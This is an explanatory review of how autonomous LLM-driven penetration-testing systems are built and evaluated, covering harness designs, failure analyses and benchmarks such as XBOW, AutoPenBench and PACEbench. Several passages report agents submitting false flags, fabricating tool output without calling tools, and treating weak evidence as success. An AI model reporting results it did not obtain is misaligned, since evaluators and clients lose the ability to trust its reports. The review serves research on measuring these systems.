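# Evaluating autonomous penetration-testing systems: capabilities, benchmarks and reproducibility

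## What an autonomous penetration test is

A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack on a computer system, meant to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In an autonomous penetration test, software replaces the human tester in deciding where to look, what to try and when to give up on an idea. The main component of that software is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Dozens of these systems now exist, and most have a published success rate. To judge those rates, readers need to know what human testers do and how experiments score a system's attempts to do the same.

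The word "simulated" can mislead, because testers often launch real attacks on real systems and data, using the tools that attackers use. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) point this out in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Penetration tests differ from malicious attacks in permission and purpose. The owner agrees beforehand to a scope, meaning the systems the tester may touch and the actions the tester may take, and receives a report at the end. In most tests, the tester looks for weaknesses that can be combined, such as a small flaw on one machine that gives limited access, which the tester can then use to gain more.

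### Who orders a test

The customer is normally the organisation that runs the system, and often a rule requires it to commission the test. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), a business that handles card data must test its defences from inside and outside the network at least once every twelve months, and again after any significant change. The tester must be qualified and organisationally independent. The business must then correct the exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to verify the corrections. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 13 open-source penetration-testing systems, also names DORA, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act for the financial sector, as a source of demand. It cites version 4.0 of the card standard, which retired at the end of 2024,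 according to *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements* (Young, 2024). The replacement, 4.0.1, added and deleted no requirements, and it was still the current version in June 2026, when the Council began collecting comments for the next one.

Human testing is slow and expensive. Peng and colleagues put a comprehensive test at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars and report that about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week. Scarfone and colleagues thought one test a year might be enough, because of the cost and the risk to the systems. But a network that changes every week and is tested once a year spends most of the year in a state nobody has tested, and this is the main commercial argument for automation. The PCI Security Standards Council still describes penetration testing as a "highly manual process" and sets as its objective an attack by "a competent manual attacker", so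 it is unclear whether an autonomous run would satisfy an assessor.

The council also says that a penetration test is not truly a test, because nobody can pass or fail it. The best outcome is a list of weaknesses that the owner did not know about, and an empty list is usually a sign of poor testing rather than a secure system. Researchers who evaluate autonomous systems do need a pass or fail result, so they plant a weakness, or choose a target with a known one, and score each attempt accordingly. This difference is one reason an autonomous system that scores well may not carry out a good penetration test.

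### What the tester knows, and what the tester does

Penetration tests differ in how much the tester is told beforehand. In a black-box test, the client provides no information about the inside of the system. In a white-box test, the tester gets full details of the network and applications, which may include the source code. A grey-box test lies between the two. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), card-industry tests are typically white-box or grey-box, and black-box tests have little value for that purpose because the tester spends time and money finding out what the client could have told them. Peng and colleagues, in one of the larger research comparisons, study only black-box testing, which separates attacking a running system from reading its code. Results from such a study may not carry over directly to commercial practice.

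Tests also differ in where the tester starts. An outsider test begins on the public internet with little more than a list of addresses, while an insider test begins behind the firewall with, for example, an ordinary employee's access.

Accounts of the stages vary in detail and agree in outline. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, a review of 81 papers, list six:

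1. Reconnaissance: finding out which machines and services exist.
2. Vulnerability scanning: checking them for likely weak points.
3. Exploitation: using a weak point to get in.
4. Privilege escalation: turning limited access into an administrator's access.
5. Lateral movement: going on from the first machine to others.
6. Reporting: telling the owner what was wrong and how serious it is.

Scarfone and colleagues' process starts with a planning phase, in which the parties agree on rules and goals, management gives its approval, and no testing takes place. Testers also return from attack to discovery, because each new foothold shows them things that were invisible from outside. In most research evaluations, people have already done the planning by building the target and writing the instruction, and few experiments grade the report, so the evaluations mainly cover discovery and attack.

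A vulnerability scan is easy to confuse with a penetration test. It compares the software on a machine with a database of known flaws, which takes seconds or minutes per machine and produces many false alarms. A scan can establish only that a weakness may exist, while a penetration tester confirms the weakness by exploiting it. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, merely trying to exploit whatever a scan finds is not an adequate penetration test. By that standard, an autonomous system that runs a scanner and then launches ready-made attacks has automated only the easier part of the work.

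A source-code audit examines the text of a program and does not require a running system. An auditor can find a flaw that no outsider could reach, but will not notice a default password on a neighboring server.

The third related activity, searching for unknown bugs, causes the most trouble in interpreting results. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, distinguish security researchers, for whom taking programs apart and writing new attacks matter most, from practitioners, who mainly look for misconfigurations and exploit publicly known flaws. Penetration testers typically belong with the practitioners, though the groups overlap, since a good tester sometimes finds a previously unrecorded flaw. Still, finding a new bug in a widely used program is only indirect evidence that an AI system could work its way through a company's badly configured network.

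### One run, from instruction to result

Suppose researchers have built a small web shop with a deliberate flaw. They use it for a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden text string, the flag. A person writes an instruction that gives the system the shop's address, permits it to attack only the shop, and tells it to retrieve the flag. The system then works without further human help.

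The language model cannot act on this instruction by itself, because it only produces text. It relies on the harness (also called the scaffold or framework), the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop to work in. The harness combines the instruction with standing text about the tester's role, the available tools and how to request one. It sends all of this to the backbone model, the language model that makes the system's decisions. The model replies with a request to use a certain tool on the shop's address. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far, and sends the longer text to the model again. The first output may be a list of the services that the machine offers. The model's second reply picks one of them to examine more closely, the third follows up an odd error message, and so on, with each step based on what the previous one found.

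This is the tool loop, and every system in the field has some version of it. Peng and colleagues define an agent as a language model with a role, the authority to make decisions and its own context window (the text it can take in at once). The web-shop system has one agent, while other designs divide planning, execution and summarising among several.

Long runs can overfill the model's context window, because security tools produce a lot of output and all of it is added to the text. Most harnesses therefore condense older material as they go. The model loses any detail left out of the summary, even if that detail turns out to be important forty steps later.

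The run ends when the agent submits a string as the flag, declares itself finished, or uses up its budget of time or money. Of the 13 systems that Peng and colleagues tested, eight produced false flags on at least one task, for instance by mistaking encoded text for the flag. Switching to stronger backbone models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did not eliminate the problem. In commercial use, a false flag could end a test early and leave the real weakness in place. EnIGMA's developers observed a related failure, described by He and colleagues, in which the model writes out tool output without having called any tool. To catch these failures, an evaluator needs the trajectory log, the full record of the system's actions and the output it received during the run.

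The closed loop is only a few years old. Before language models, researchers trained attack programs by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, often in simulated networks. These programs struggled with the enormous number of possible actions and with seeing only part of the network. In July 2023, Happe and Cito connected GPT-3.5 to a practice machine in a closed loop. PentestGPT, a month later, used a language model to plan the attack and keep track of it, while a human carried out every step and passed the results back. Systems with direct access to tools followed, then teams of agents, and from 2025, models trained by reinforcement learning on security tasks.

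### What an evaluation has to fix

Experiments with autonomous penetration-testing systems usually report how many tasks the system solved out of the total. This score means little unless the experimenters have fixed and reported the target, what the system knows at the start, the check for success, the budget, and the number of runs.

The target environment is the deliberately vulnerable machine, application or network that the system must attack. It may range from a single puzzle to a model of a company's network. Small choices in its construction can decide the result. Happe and Cito first tried their own prototype on a training machine with several weaknesses, and found that the language models always took the same easy way in, so the experiment could not test the harder ones. Their later testbed had a separate machine for each class of weakness.

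Starting knowledge strongly affects how well an autonomous system performs. In a 2024 experiment described by He and colleagues, researchers tested GPT-4 on fifteen vulnerabilities from recent entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The model exploited 87% of them when given the catalogue's descriptions and 7% without them. Human help during a test has a similar effect. On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, an autonomous agent succeeded on 21% and a version with human assistance on 64%.

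Checking for success in a CTF task is simple, since a program compares the submitted string with the true flag. Other targets require checking the state of the machine, such as whether the attacker obtained administrator access or altered the database. Both kinds of check must be independent of the agent, because agents often report flags that do not exist. All 18 prototypes that Happe and Cito reviewed were evaluated by success rate, and six were also evaluated by progress through intermediate steps.

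The budget is the limit on steps, time or money at which an unsuccessful run is stopped. Only half of the papers in the same review gave one. Their limits ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from ten minutes to 48 hours. A system that fails within ten minutes might have succeeded within 48 hours, so a reader who doesn't know the limit cannot tell whether the system was weak or the budget was too small.

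A run is one attempt by one system at one task from a fresh start. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same system can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Happe and Cito found a median of five runs per model in the papers they reviewed, and they recommend at least five, with a limit of at least 32 steps per run. They based both recommendations on averages across those papers, so the figures reflect common practice more than a calculation of how many runs or steps are enough.

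Five runs seems too few. A study reported by He and colleagues put several agents through one attack scenario a hundred times each, with success rates from 25% for the weakest to 85% for the strongest. With a single run each, those two agents would tie about a third of the time, and the weaker would win nearly 4% of the time. Agents with closer success rates are much harder to tell apart. Even over five runs, an agent that succeeds exactly half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of scoring either 0% or 100%.

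## How the systems are built

Two systems with the same backbone model can behave quite differently, because the harness controls what information the model receives at each step and what it can do next. Peng and colleagues compare harnesses on five points: the number of agents, the form of the plan, the memory, the tools, and the use of outside knowledge. The simplest comparison is with a plain-agent baseline, a general coding agent given a simple instruction and no security-specific harness. According to *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), such an agent can run code but has no security-specific planner, persistent memory, knowledge base or tree search. PentestGPT V2 has all four. Its score therefore reflects both the model and these additions, and a developer's description does not reliably show which additions contributed to it.

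### One agent or several

In a single-agent system, one agent reads the instruction and all the tool output, and decides what to try, how to try it, and what the result means. This avoids losing information in handovers between agents. On long runs, though, the agent may overlook an important clue in old output and keep pursuing a false lead.

Multi-agent designs are meant to prevent this by dividing the work. Typically, a planner sets a task based on the goal and a summary of progress, an executor runs the tools and reports back, and a summariser shortens the report. Each agent reads only what its role requires. The weak point is the handover between agents. In sub-agent-autopt, one of the 13 systems that Peng and colleagues tested, the executor passed back so little information after a failure that the planner could issue nearly the same task again. In H-Pentest, three planners advised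 one executor and sometimes gave it conflicting suggestions.

CTFSOLVER avoids most handovers by running agents in parallel. One agent explores the target and makes suggestions. Several identical solvers then each follow a different suggestion, and the harness can stop the rest once one succeeds. Peng and colleagues class this as a multi-agent system but note that its second half is closer to several single agents working side by side. One CTFSOLVER run contains several attempts, which gives it an advantage over one run of a single-agent system unless both have the same total budget.

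Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. PentestGPT V2's developers call it a single-agent system, although it has a separate summariser. In ARACNE and AutoAttacker, the summariser counts as an agent. Peng and colleagues, whose definition of an agent includes the authority to make decisions, list PentestGPT V2's summariser among the agent roles, though how much a summariser decides is debatable. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) defines a single-agent system as one with "a single reasoning engine", which leaves open whether a summariser running on the same model is a second engine.

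The surveys also classify some systems differently. Peng and colleagues discuss Incalmo, a system for attacking networks of several machines, under single-agent designs, while He and colleagues use it as their main example of multi-agent coordination. He and colleagues also present PentestAgent as their example of a single agent with tools, but they describe it as a "four-agent pipeline" and mark it as multi-agent in their table. Any claim that one kind of architecture outperforms the other therefore depends partly on whose classification is used.

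A system whose source code defines several agents may run only one. CyberStrikeAI has a summariser that starts when the context reaches a set length, but every run that Peng and colleagues logged ended before that point. XBow-Competition, which runs on the commercial coding agent Kimi CLI, defines a sub-agent for software engineering that the main agent never called. Peng and colleagues therefore counted both as single-agent systems. They counted Tinyctfer as one too, but for a weaker reason, which is that its developers define no further agents and outsiders cannot see the internal workings of Claude Code, the commercial coding agent it runs on. These three systems are the main evidence for the study's conclusion that one agent often does as well as several, so the conclusion depends on this reclassification.

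### Planning as a line, a tree or a graph

A planner takes the goal and the findings so far and outputs the next task. Systems use one because a run may start from a single web address and take hundreds of steps, with many possible wrong turns.

The simplest plan is linear. Tinyctfer has no separate planner, and its one agent follows the tool loop. Other linear systems fix the phases in advance. PentestAgent, for example, gathers information, then analyses weaknesses, then exploits them. Linear plans work well on short tasks but badly when a tester needs to return to an earlier step, for instance to explore again after gaining new access.

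PentestGPT uses a task tree to keep alternatives open. The target is at the root, possible lines of attack are the branches, and each task has a status. When one branch fails, the model can return to the fork and choose another. However, a discovery on one branch does not easily reach the others, so a password found on one may go unused on another that needs it. As *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) explains, the tree is also kept in the context window as structured text. It takes up space there, and the model has to keep it accurate itself.

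VulnBot organizes tasks in a graph, which can join branches as well as split them. Arrows show which tasks depend on which, so one task can wait for two separate findings while unrelated tasks go ahead. But VulnBot uses its graphs within three fixed phases: reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation. If reconnaissance misses an important service, rearranging the later tasks will not find it.

LuaN1aoAgent's agents share two graphs. The task graph records what they have done and what remains, and the causal graph links pieces of evidence to hypotheses and confirmed weaknesses. After a failure, one component looks for the cause in the causal graph, and others revise the task graph accordingly. In any such design, a false conclusion in the graph can mislead every agent that reads it. Agents may also neglect what the graph contains. On one task, after gaining higher privileges, LuaN1aoAgent often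 kept seeking more without using information it had already found on the home page.

CheckMate goes furthest by handing the planning to a conventional program. Each action comes with a description of its required conditions and its effects, and the program works out which sequences are logically possible. This guards against contradictory plans, but as *Staying on the Attack Path* points out, it depends heavily on the actions and conditions people define beforehand.

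A plan may not keep its intended structure when the system runs. CHYing's planner typically offered two routes with a confidence rating for each, but the agent in charge often simply took the higher-rated one, so the branching plan became linear in practice. In part of newmapta's workflow, the planner ran before the target had been examined. It advised gathering information, finding weaknesses and exploiting them, which the developers could have written into the instruction.

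### Memory and its compression

A memory component shortens the tool output and the history of the run, and should keep whatever later steps will need. Systems differ greatly in when they start to compress. H-Pentest does so at 6,400 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word, while CyberStrikeAI waits until it has used 90% of its limit. PentestGPT V2 begins to summarise less relevant material when its context window is 40% full, and above 70% it deletes older material while keeping the main findings. Early compression can lose important details because nobody yet knows which ones they are. Peng and colleagues blame H-Pentest's low threshold for much of its decline on harder tasks. CHYing uses a cruder method, keeping only the latest ten messages, and in complex tasks it repeated things it had already tried.

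CTFSOLVER gives each solver a small task and a low limit on rounds, which usually keeps the context short. It has no compression, and on one task a tool returned so much unfiltered output that the context overflowed.

Another approach is to keep notes outside the context window. Tinyctfer's agent wrote notes often but rarely read them. Peng and colleagues found only two logs in which it did. In one, it was summing up at the end of the run, and in the other, the note led it to try a wrong direction repeatedly. CHYing's code includes a tool for saving successful findings, but its developers never gave any agent access to it. SickHackShark inserts the notes into the model's input at every round, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them. A published description that mentions "long-term memory" could fit any of these systems, and only the trajectory logs show whether the memory affected a decision.

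### Tools and how the model calls them

The tool layer carries out the model's requests and returns the output. Most systems offer a command line or a way to run Python code, and many add specialised security tools. Some also support interactive tools, such as a debugger or a browser, which stay open while the agent responds to their output.

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a command as ordinary text. Many newer systems require a structured request with named fields, which is easier for software to check. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced, places tools in separate services behind a common interface. A harness can then give a reconnaissance agent access only to reconnaissance tools. Other systems package a sequence of operations as a single "skill", so the model has fewer details to get wrong.

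Models still invent tool options, assume that absent programs are present, or misread output. He and colleagues cite an analysis of VulnBot that attributed about 19.7% of failures to errors in calling tools. Restricting how an agent uses its tools can also cause problems. Tinyctfer's agent has to run its checks through Python scripts, even where a single shell command would do. On one task, its script reported only that the target had blocked an attempt, whereas a plain agent also built on Claude Code received the target's full reply and could adjust. A list of available tools would not show this difference, because it lies in the output the model receives.

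Comparisons involving PentestGPT need particular care because results under that name in different papers may concern quite different systems. In the original version, a person carries out the commands and may know which programs are installed. Peng and colleagues tested a modified version that runs by itself.

### Outside knowledge and how the system retrieves it

Researchers publish new vulnerabilities every day, including after a model's training ends, so many systems add a knowledge base. The harness searches it for passages relevant to the current situation and adds them to the model's input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The passages may come from collections of attack techniques, write-ups (published accounts of how someone solved a CTF task), or standard catalogues such as the CVE list.

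VulnBot searches security manuals that its developers split into 750-word pieces. It retrieves the pieces closest in meaning to the query, and a second model reranks them. Searching by meaning tolerates differences in wording, but it barely distinguishes two versions of a program, even though a flaw may exist in only one of them. Exact matching distinguishes the versions but finds nothing if the knowledge base lists the program under another name. Some systems let the model choose what to look up. For example, Cruiser's agent can list the available files and open one, and PentestAgent can search the web.

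Retrieval typically fails by returning a passage that matches the query but not the target, so the agent pursues a weakness that isn't there. Peng and colleagues got better results from several systems after removing the knowledge base. Evaluators also need to know what the knowledge base contains, because a stored write-up might include the solution to the task they set. A web search might also return it.

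### Four phases of development

A July 2026 survey by He and colleagues divides the field's history into four phases, each after the first responding to a limitation of the one before. In the first (2023), a person had to carry out every command. In the second (2023 to 2024), the model could use tools directly, but long runs overfilled its context. In the third (2024 to 2025), several agents shared the work, but they still learned from human demonstrations and so were limited to techniques human testers already knew.

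The fourth phase (2025 to 2026) is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward when a program confirms a result, such as a captured flag or administrator access. This lets it learn approaches that do not appear in any demonstration. But successful attacks are rare, so training takes many attempts, and resetting the target after each one costs money.

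The history is less orderly than this account. Happe and Cito's closed loop preceded PentestGPT by a month, so the second phase began before the first. The fourth phase is defined by how the model is trained, regardless of the number of agents. Peng and colleagues also observe that single-agent designs are becoming more common again because newer models cope better with long contexts. He and colleagues conclude that advances came from specific architectural improvements rather than from larger models alone. The leading results they give for the four phases support this conclusion only weakly, because they come from different models on different targets.

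### Where runs break down

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, studied 360 complete trajectory logs to find out why systems fail. They gave three systems the same 20 tasks, each involving a known vulnerability, and ran each system on every task three times with each of two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. The systems were PentestGPT, with a person executing its commands; EnIGMA, a CTF system with interactive tools; and a GitHub project called PentestAgent, which is separate from the research system of that name. Of the 360 runs, 291 failed. Two of the researchers assigned each failed run every root cause that applied, so the percentages add up to more than 100. A third expert helped to resolve disagreements.

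| Failure mode | Root cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and grounding | Connects the vulnerability with the wrong part of the target | 42.6% |
| Knowledge and grounding | Cannot construct a working attack procedure | 80.8% |
| Planning and path control | Drifts away from the relevant route | 56.0% |
| Planning and path control | Repeats a failed action within the same run | 66.7% |
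| Planning and path control | Repeats a failed approach in another run | 35.7% |
| Execution and tool use | Uses a suitable tool incorrectly | 39.9% |
| Execution and tool use | Assumes programs, files or other resources that are absent | 56.4% |
| Evidence and verification | Gets partway but cannot obtain the required evidence | 7.9% |
| Evidence and verification | Mistakes weak evidence for success | 49.8% |

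The instructions named the vulnerability, so these systems did not have to discover it. Most still failed to apply that knowledge to the target machine. In 216 of the 291 failed runs, the main obstacle was locating the vulnerable part of the target or triggering the flaw.

Each system's design affected how it failed. PentestGPT wrongly assumed that some resource was present in 27% to 29% of its failed runs, depending on the model, compared with 61% to 80% for PentestAgent. The person executing PentestGPT's commands probably accounts for much of the difference. Despite its task tree, PentestGPT drifted from the relevant route in about half of its failed runs with either model. EnIGMA treated weak evidence as proof of success in more than 80% of its failed runs.

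These figures show how often each problem occurred, but the most frequent problem may not be the one that stopped a run. Some of the categories were also hard to apply. In a trial on 60 runs, the two annotators' agreement on the most common cause, failure to construct a working procedure, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yu and colleagues treat repetition across runs as a sign of poor memory, but each run started afresh, so the system had no earlier failures to remember. Both models are well behind the best available in December 2026, so the proportions may have changed.

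In a broader review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026, five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, found that agents can handle separate stages of a test but often lose track of credentials (such as passwords), sessions (connections that are already logged in) and routes (paths through the network to other machines) between stages. Markovic (2026) reports these findings in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. The problem is easy to miss in single-machine tasks. An agent may try a password on the wrong machine or rely on a connection that has since closed. It may then pass the error on to other agents.

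Better compression would solve only part of the problem, because even an accurate summary can mislead the agent an hour later if the network has changed. The reviewers attribute most failures in lateral movement to outdated information about the network. They recommend recording where each credential came from, which target the agent may try it on, and when it expires.

Incalmo keeps a record of the machines it finds as it moves through a network. It reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the strongest competing system did so in three, which suggests that better record-keeping can help. Incalmo also separates planning from execution, so the difference cannot be attributed to the record alone. Such a record matters much less on a task with only one machine, so a system can score well there with a memory that would be inadequate on a company network.

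## Test targets, and whether models have seen them before

A system's success rate depends heavily on what it attacks. When *CVE-Bench* appeared in 2025, the best agent could exploit up to 13% of its vulnerable web applications. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported a 31% success rate for automated attacks on 12 web scenarios, and *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 69.3% on 300 servers. These figures can't be compared directly or read as a trend, because the three groups used different models, told their agents different amounts about the targets and counted different things as success.

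A benchmark is a fixed set of target environments with a rule for scoring a system's performance on them. Peng and colleagues sort the benchmarks in this field into five kinds by how much of a penetration test they cover.

| Kind | Examples and size | A good score supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF tasks | InterCode-CTF, 100 tasks; NYU CTF Bench, 200; Cybench, 40; XBOW, 104 | Command of particular techniques | Planning a whole attack |
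| Single machines | AutoPenBench, 22 constructed tasks; AI-Pentest-Benchmark, 13 VulnHub machines; CheckMate, 120 containers | Taking an attack from discovery to control of one machine | Moving through a network |
| Multi-machine networks | GOAD, 5 machines in its main lab; PACEbench, 5 lateral-movement tasks | Using access to one machine to reach another | Performance on large, changing company networks |
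| Known CVEs | CVE-Bench, 40 applications; AutoPenBench, 11 further tasks; PACEbench, 27 further environments | Turning a published vulnerability into a working attack | Strategy over a complete test |
| Single stages | PentestEval, 346 tasks in 12 scenarios; a Linux privilege-escalation benchmark, 13 machines | Locating the weak stage | Completing a test unaided |

Most of these sizes come from Peng and colleagues, whose review contains a few errors. They give AI-Pentest-Benchmark 13 machines in the text but 6 in a table. The 13 is probably right, because the text divides those machines into 152 subtasks and the 6 repeats the entry on the line above. They list 100 tasks for Cybench, but its developers describe 40. Their table counts GOAD as five environments, although its main lab is one network of five machines.

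### Capture-the-flag tasks

Most CTF benchmarks reuse puzzles from human competitions. InterCode-CTF draws on picoCTF, NYU CTF Bench on the CSAW contest, and Cybench on four recent competitions. Only some of the puzzles resemble penetration testing. Others require the player to break a cipher or work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Researchers like the format because the tasks are easy to run and can be scored exactly. A task usually runs as one service in one container, an isolated software environment that they can reset after each run.

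With a single service, there is little to map and no wrong machine to waste time on. Unlike a real tester, the player also knows that a weakness exists. Luo and colleagues object that finding a string in a file is a different goal from gaining control of a machine, and reveals little about the harm an attacker could have done.

Many developers report a score on the XBOW tasks. XBOW, a company that sells an autonomous testing system, asked several penetration-testing firms to write new web tasks so that it could compare its system with professional testers. According to the project's documentation, quoted in ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks*, the contractors were to imitate the kinds of weakness that XBOW's security staff met in their own work. ZeroPath, another security company, calls the results "toy applications", mostly in Python and PHP. Redpick's *XBOW CTF Lab*, a page from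 a third vendor, lists 45 easy tasks, 51 medium and 8 hard, spread over 18 categories of vulnerability. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run in another user's browser, accounts for 23 tasks.

Some tasks require a combination of vulnerabilities, although Redpick describes each task as having a single exploitable one. One such task in Peng and colleagues' experiment involves a default password, access to files outside the permitted folder and a flaw in how the site builds its pages.

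Peng and colleagues used only 22 of the 104 tasks (9 easy, 9 medium and 4 hard), after excluding those they considered pure puzzles. If their difficulty labels match Redpick's, they took half of the hard tasks and fewer than a fifth of the others, so a system should score lower on their selection than on the full set. When 0sec (2026), a security vendor, tried to build all 104 tasks on a clean machine in April 2026, 39 failed because outside software they relied on had changed or disappeared. Anyone who reports a score out of 104 after that date has presumably repaired some of the tasks, and two teams may have repaired them differently.

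### Single machines

In a single-machine benchmark, the agent starts outside one computer and tries to gain control of it. The most realistic benchmarks use complete operating systems from VulnHub or Hack The Box, two collections of practice machines for human learners. These machines usually run several services, and the attacker often has to combine weaknesses. They were not designed for automated scoring, and Luo and colleagues note that they generally lack a built-in way to confirm a break-in or track an agent's progress. Researchers therefore tend to use few of them. PTFusion's developers used six, and RefPentester's developers used one.

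CheckMate's developers reached 120 targets by using Vulhub, which is easily confused with VulnHub but packages one vulnerable program per container. Peng and colleagues also classify these containers as single machines. The larger sample gives a steadier average, but the containers leave out most of what makes a whole machine difficult.

AutoPenBench combines 22 constructed tasks, covering access control, web security, network security and cryptography, with 11 that recreate well-known real vulnerabilities. In *AutoPenBench* (2024), the autonomous agent, running on GPT-4o, solved six of the constructed tasks and one of the real ones. On the real vulnerabilities, it always found the target machine but tended to rely on the network scanner's description of each service. It didn't interact with the service enough to identify the vulnerable application behind it, a problem that would not show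 up in a CTF task that supplies the application's address.

The choice of machine can also make a test much easier. In *APT-Agent* (2026), a system running on the same model succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84%) against Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. Ready-made attacks existed for all seven services tested. Where the agent had to guess a password, the researchers supplied a short list that included the correct one, which was sensible because they wanted to test the agent's decisions, not the speed of a guessing tool. Given these advantages, the harness can hardly explain the whole gap between 84% here and 21% on AutoPenBench.

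### Three hundred servers from thirty vulnerabilities

Luo and colleagues built their servers because they thought existing targets gave the tester too many hints. A real server runs several programs, most of them secure, and the tester has to find the vulnerable one.

From the CVE entries published from 2015 to 2025, the researchers kept flaws in free and open-source software that they could reproduce reliably and that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. This left 30 vulnerabilities in 25 programs. They then assembled 14 services that internet-wide scans had found to be common, such as databases, mail servers and web servers. Each was in its latest stable version and had no publicly known exploitable flaw.

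Each target server combines one vulnerable program with non-vulnerable services drawn at random from the pool, one in the easier tier and three in the harder tier. When two programs needed the same network port or would not run together, the researchers drew again. They made five servers per vulnerability in each tier, for a total of 300 (30 vulnerabilities × 5 servers × 2 tiers), and no two have the same combination of services.

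The agent received only its own network address and the target's. A run succeeded if the agent got a working command line on the target, which the researchers checked on the target itself. They stopped unsuccessful runs at a preset limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. Each model had three runs per server, and one success was enough to count, so the published rates are higher than single-run rates would be.

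Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first among the 19 models, with 69.3% in the easier tier and 68.7% in the harder one. Claude Opus 4.5 was just behind. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, came last with 12.0% and 10.7%. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the top score doesn't measure what the best models of December 2026 can do.

The additional services made little difference. Luo and colleagues report that success was 7.3% higher in relative terms in the easier tier, with averages of about 39% and 36%. Perhaps the models are good at picking out the vulnerable program, but three up-to-date services may also do little to hide it. An old company server is more likely to contain outdated programs whose flaws don't help an attacker, and those would waste far more of an agent's time.

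The 300 servers are also less varied than their number suggests, because every flaw appears on ten of them. A model that can exploit one flaw may therefore succeed ten times. The paper's confidence intervals match those for 150 independent servers per tier, so they are probably too narrow. The scores correlate strongly with those on LiveBench, a test of general ability (0.89 in the easier tier and 0.83 in the harder one, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so the test may measure general competence as much as security skill. A run ended once the model gained a command line on one machine, and no defender tried to stop it.

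### Networks of several machines

On a network, the agent has to use what it gains on one machine to reach the next. GOAD (Game of Active Directory) reproduces a small company network run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, computers and permissions. Its main lab has five virtual machines in three domains, which are groups of accounts and computers managed together. Two domains belong to one larger unit, called a forest, and the third belongs to another, so an attacker has boundaries to cross. Peng and colleagues consider GOAD closer to a real company's Active Directory network than the single-machine and container-based targets they reviewed. Incalmo's networks have 25 to 50 machines each, and its developers modelled them on public reports of real attacks and on earlier research.

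PACEbench has 32 environments that progress in stages. The first have a single vulnerable target, and later ones surround the target with harmless machines, then require lateral movement, and finally add firewalls. In the lateral-movement tasks, the agent cannot reach the inner machines directly and must first break into an outer one. An agent that does well in the early environments and badly in the later ones probably struggles more with the surroundings than with exploiting individual flaws.

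Only five of the PACEbench tasks involve lateral movement, though, so one lucky run can raise an agent's lateral-movement score by 20 percentage points. Benchmarks typically have few such tasks because networks are expensive to build and maintain. Test networks also have much less activity than a real company's network, where employees log in and out and administrators change things. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested their models on their own cyber ranges, but Luo and colleagues complain that neither company discloses enough about the targets or the harness for others to repeat the work.

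### Known vulnerabilities

A benchmark of known CVEs tests whether an agent can turn a published vulnerability into a working attack. CVE-Bench contains 40 web applications with critical-severity vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024. AutoPenBench includes 11 real vulnerabilities, which date from as early as 2014 and include famous ones such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell.

Luo and colleagues think several of these benchmarks help the agent too much. CVE-Bench gives it the target's address and port and a detailed goal, and in some cases explains what kind of file to send and where. This help is defensible in a test of whether a model can carry out an attack it already understands, but it makes the result a poor predictor of how the model would do in a black-box test, where finding the vulnerable part is much of the work.

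The selection of vulnerabilities is also biased toward open-source software with flaws that are easy to recreate. Vendors of closed-source software usually disclose a flaw only after they have fixed it, which leaves outsiders with no vulnerable copy to test. Even open-source flaws can be hard to recreate when the description is vague, a container no longer works or nobody recorded which other software the program needed. These benchmarks therefore offer little evidence about the commercial products that companies also depend on.

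### Single stages

When an agent fails an end-to-end test, the score does not show where it went wrong. A stage benchmark starts the agent partway through the attack. For instance, the Linux privilege-escalation benchmark gives the agent an ordinary user's access to each of 13 machines, and it only has to gain administrator access.

PentestEval covers much more of the process. Yang and colleagues divide a test into six stages:

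1. Collect information about the target.
2. Gather weaknesses that might affect it.
3. Filter out those that do not apply, such as a Windows flaw on a Linux machine.
4. Decide which weakness to attack next.
5. Generate the attack.
6. Revise it if it fails.

A fixed set of conventional tools carries out the first of the six stages, so the models handle only the other five. Two certified testers designed the 12 scenarios, drawing on reports of real incidents, and three other experts wrote the reference answers and checked one another's work. One scenario includes a previously undisclosed vulnerability. The scenarios range in complexity from five recorded weaknesses to 94.

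The nine models did worst at choosing the next weakness and at generating the attack, averaging about 0.25 out of 1 on each. In separate start-to-finish runs of existing systems, PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of attempts when a person carried out its commands and in 31% when the process was automatic. VulnBot succeeded in 6% and PentestAgent in 3%. These results are dated, since the models range from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7. The method is less dated, but a model could lose marks for finding a workable route that the experts left out of the reference.

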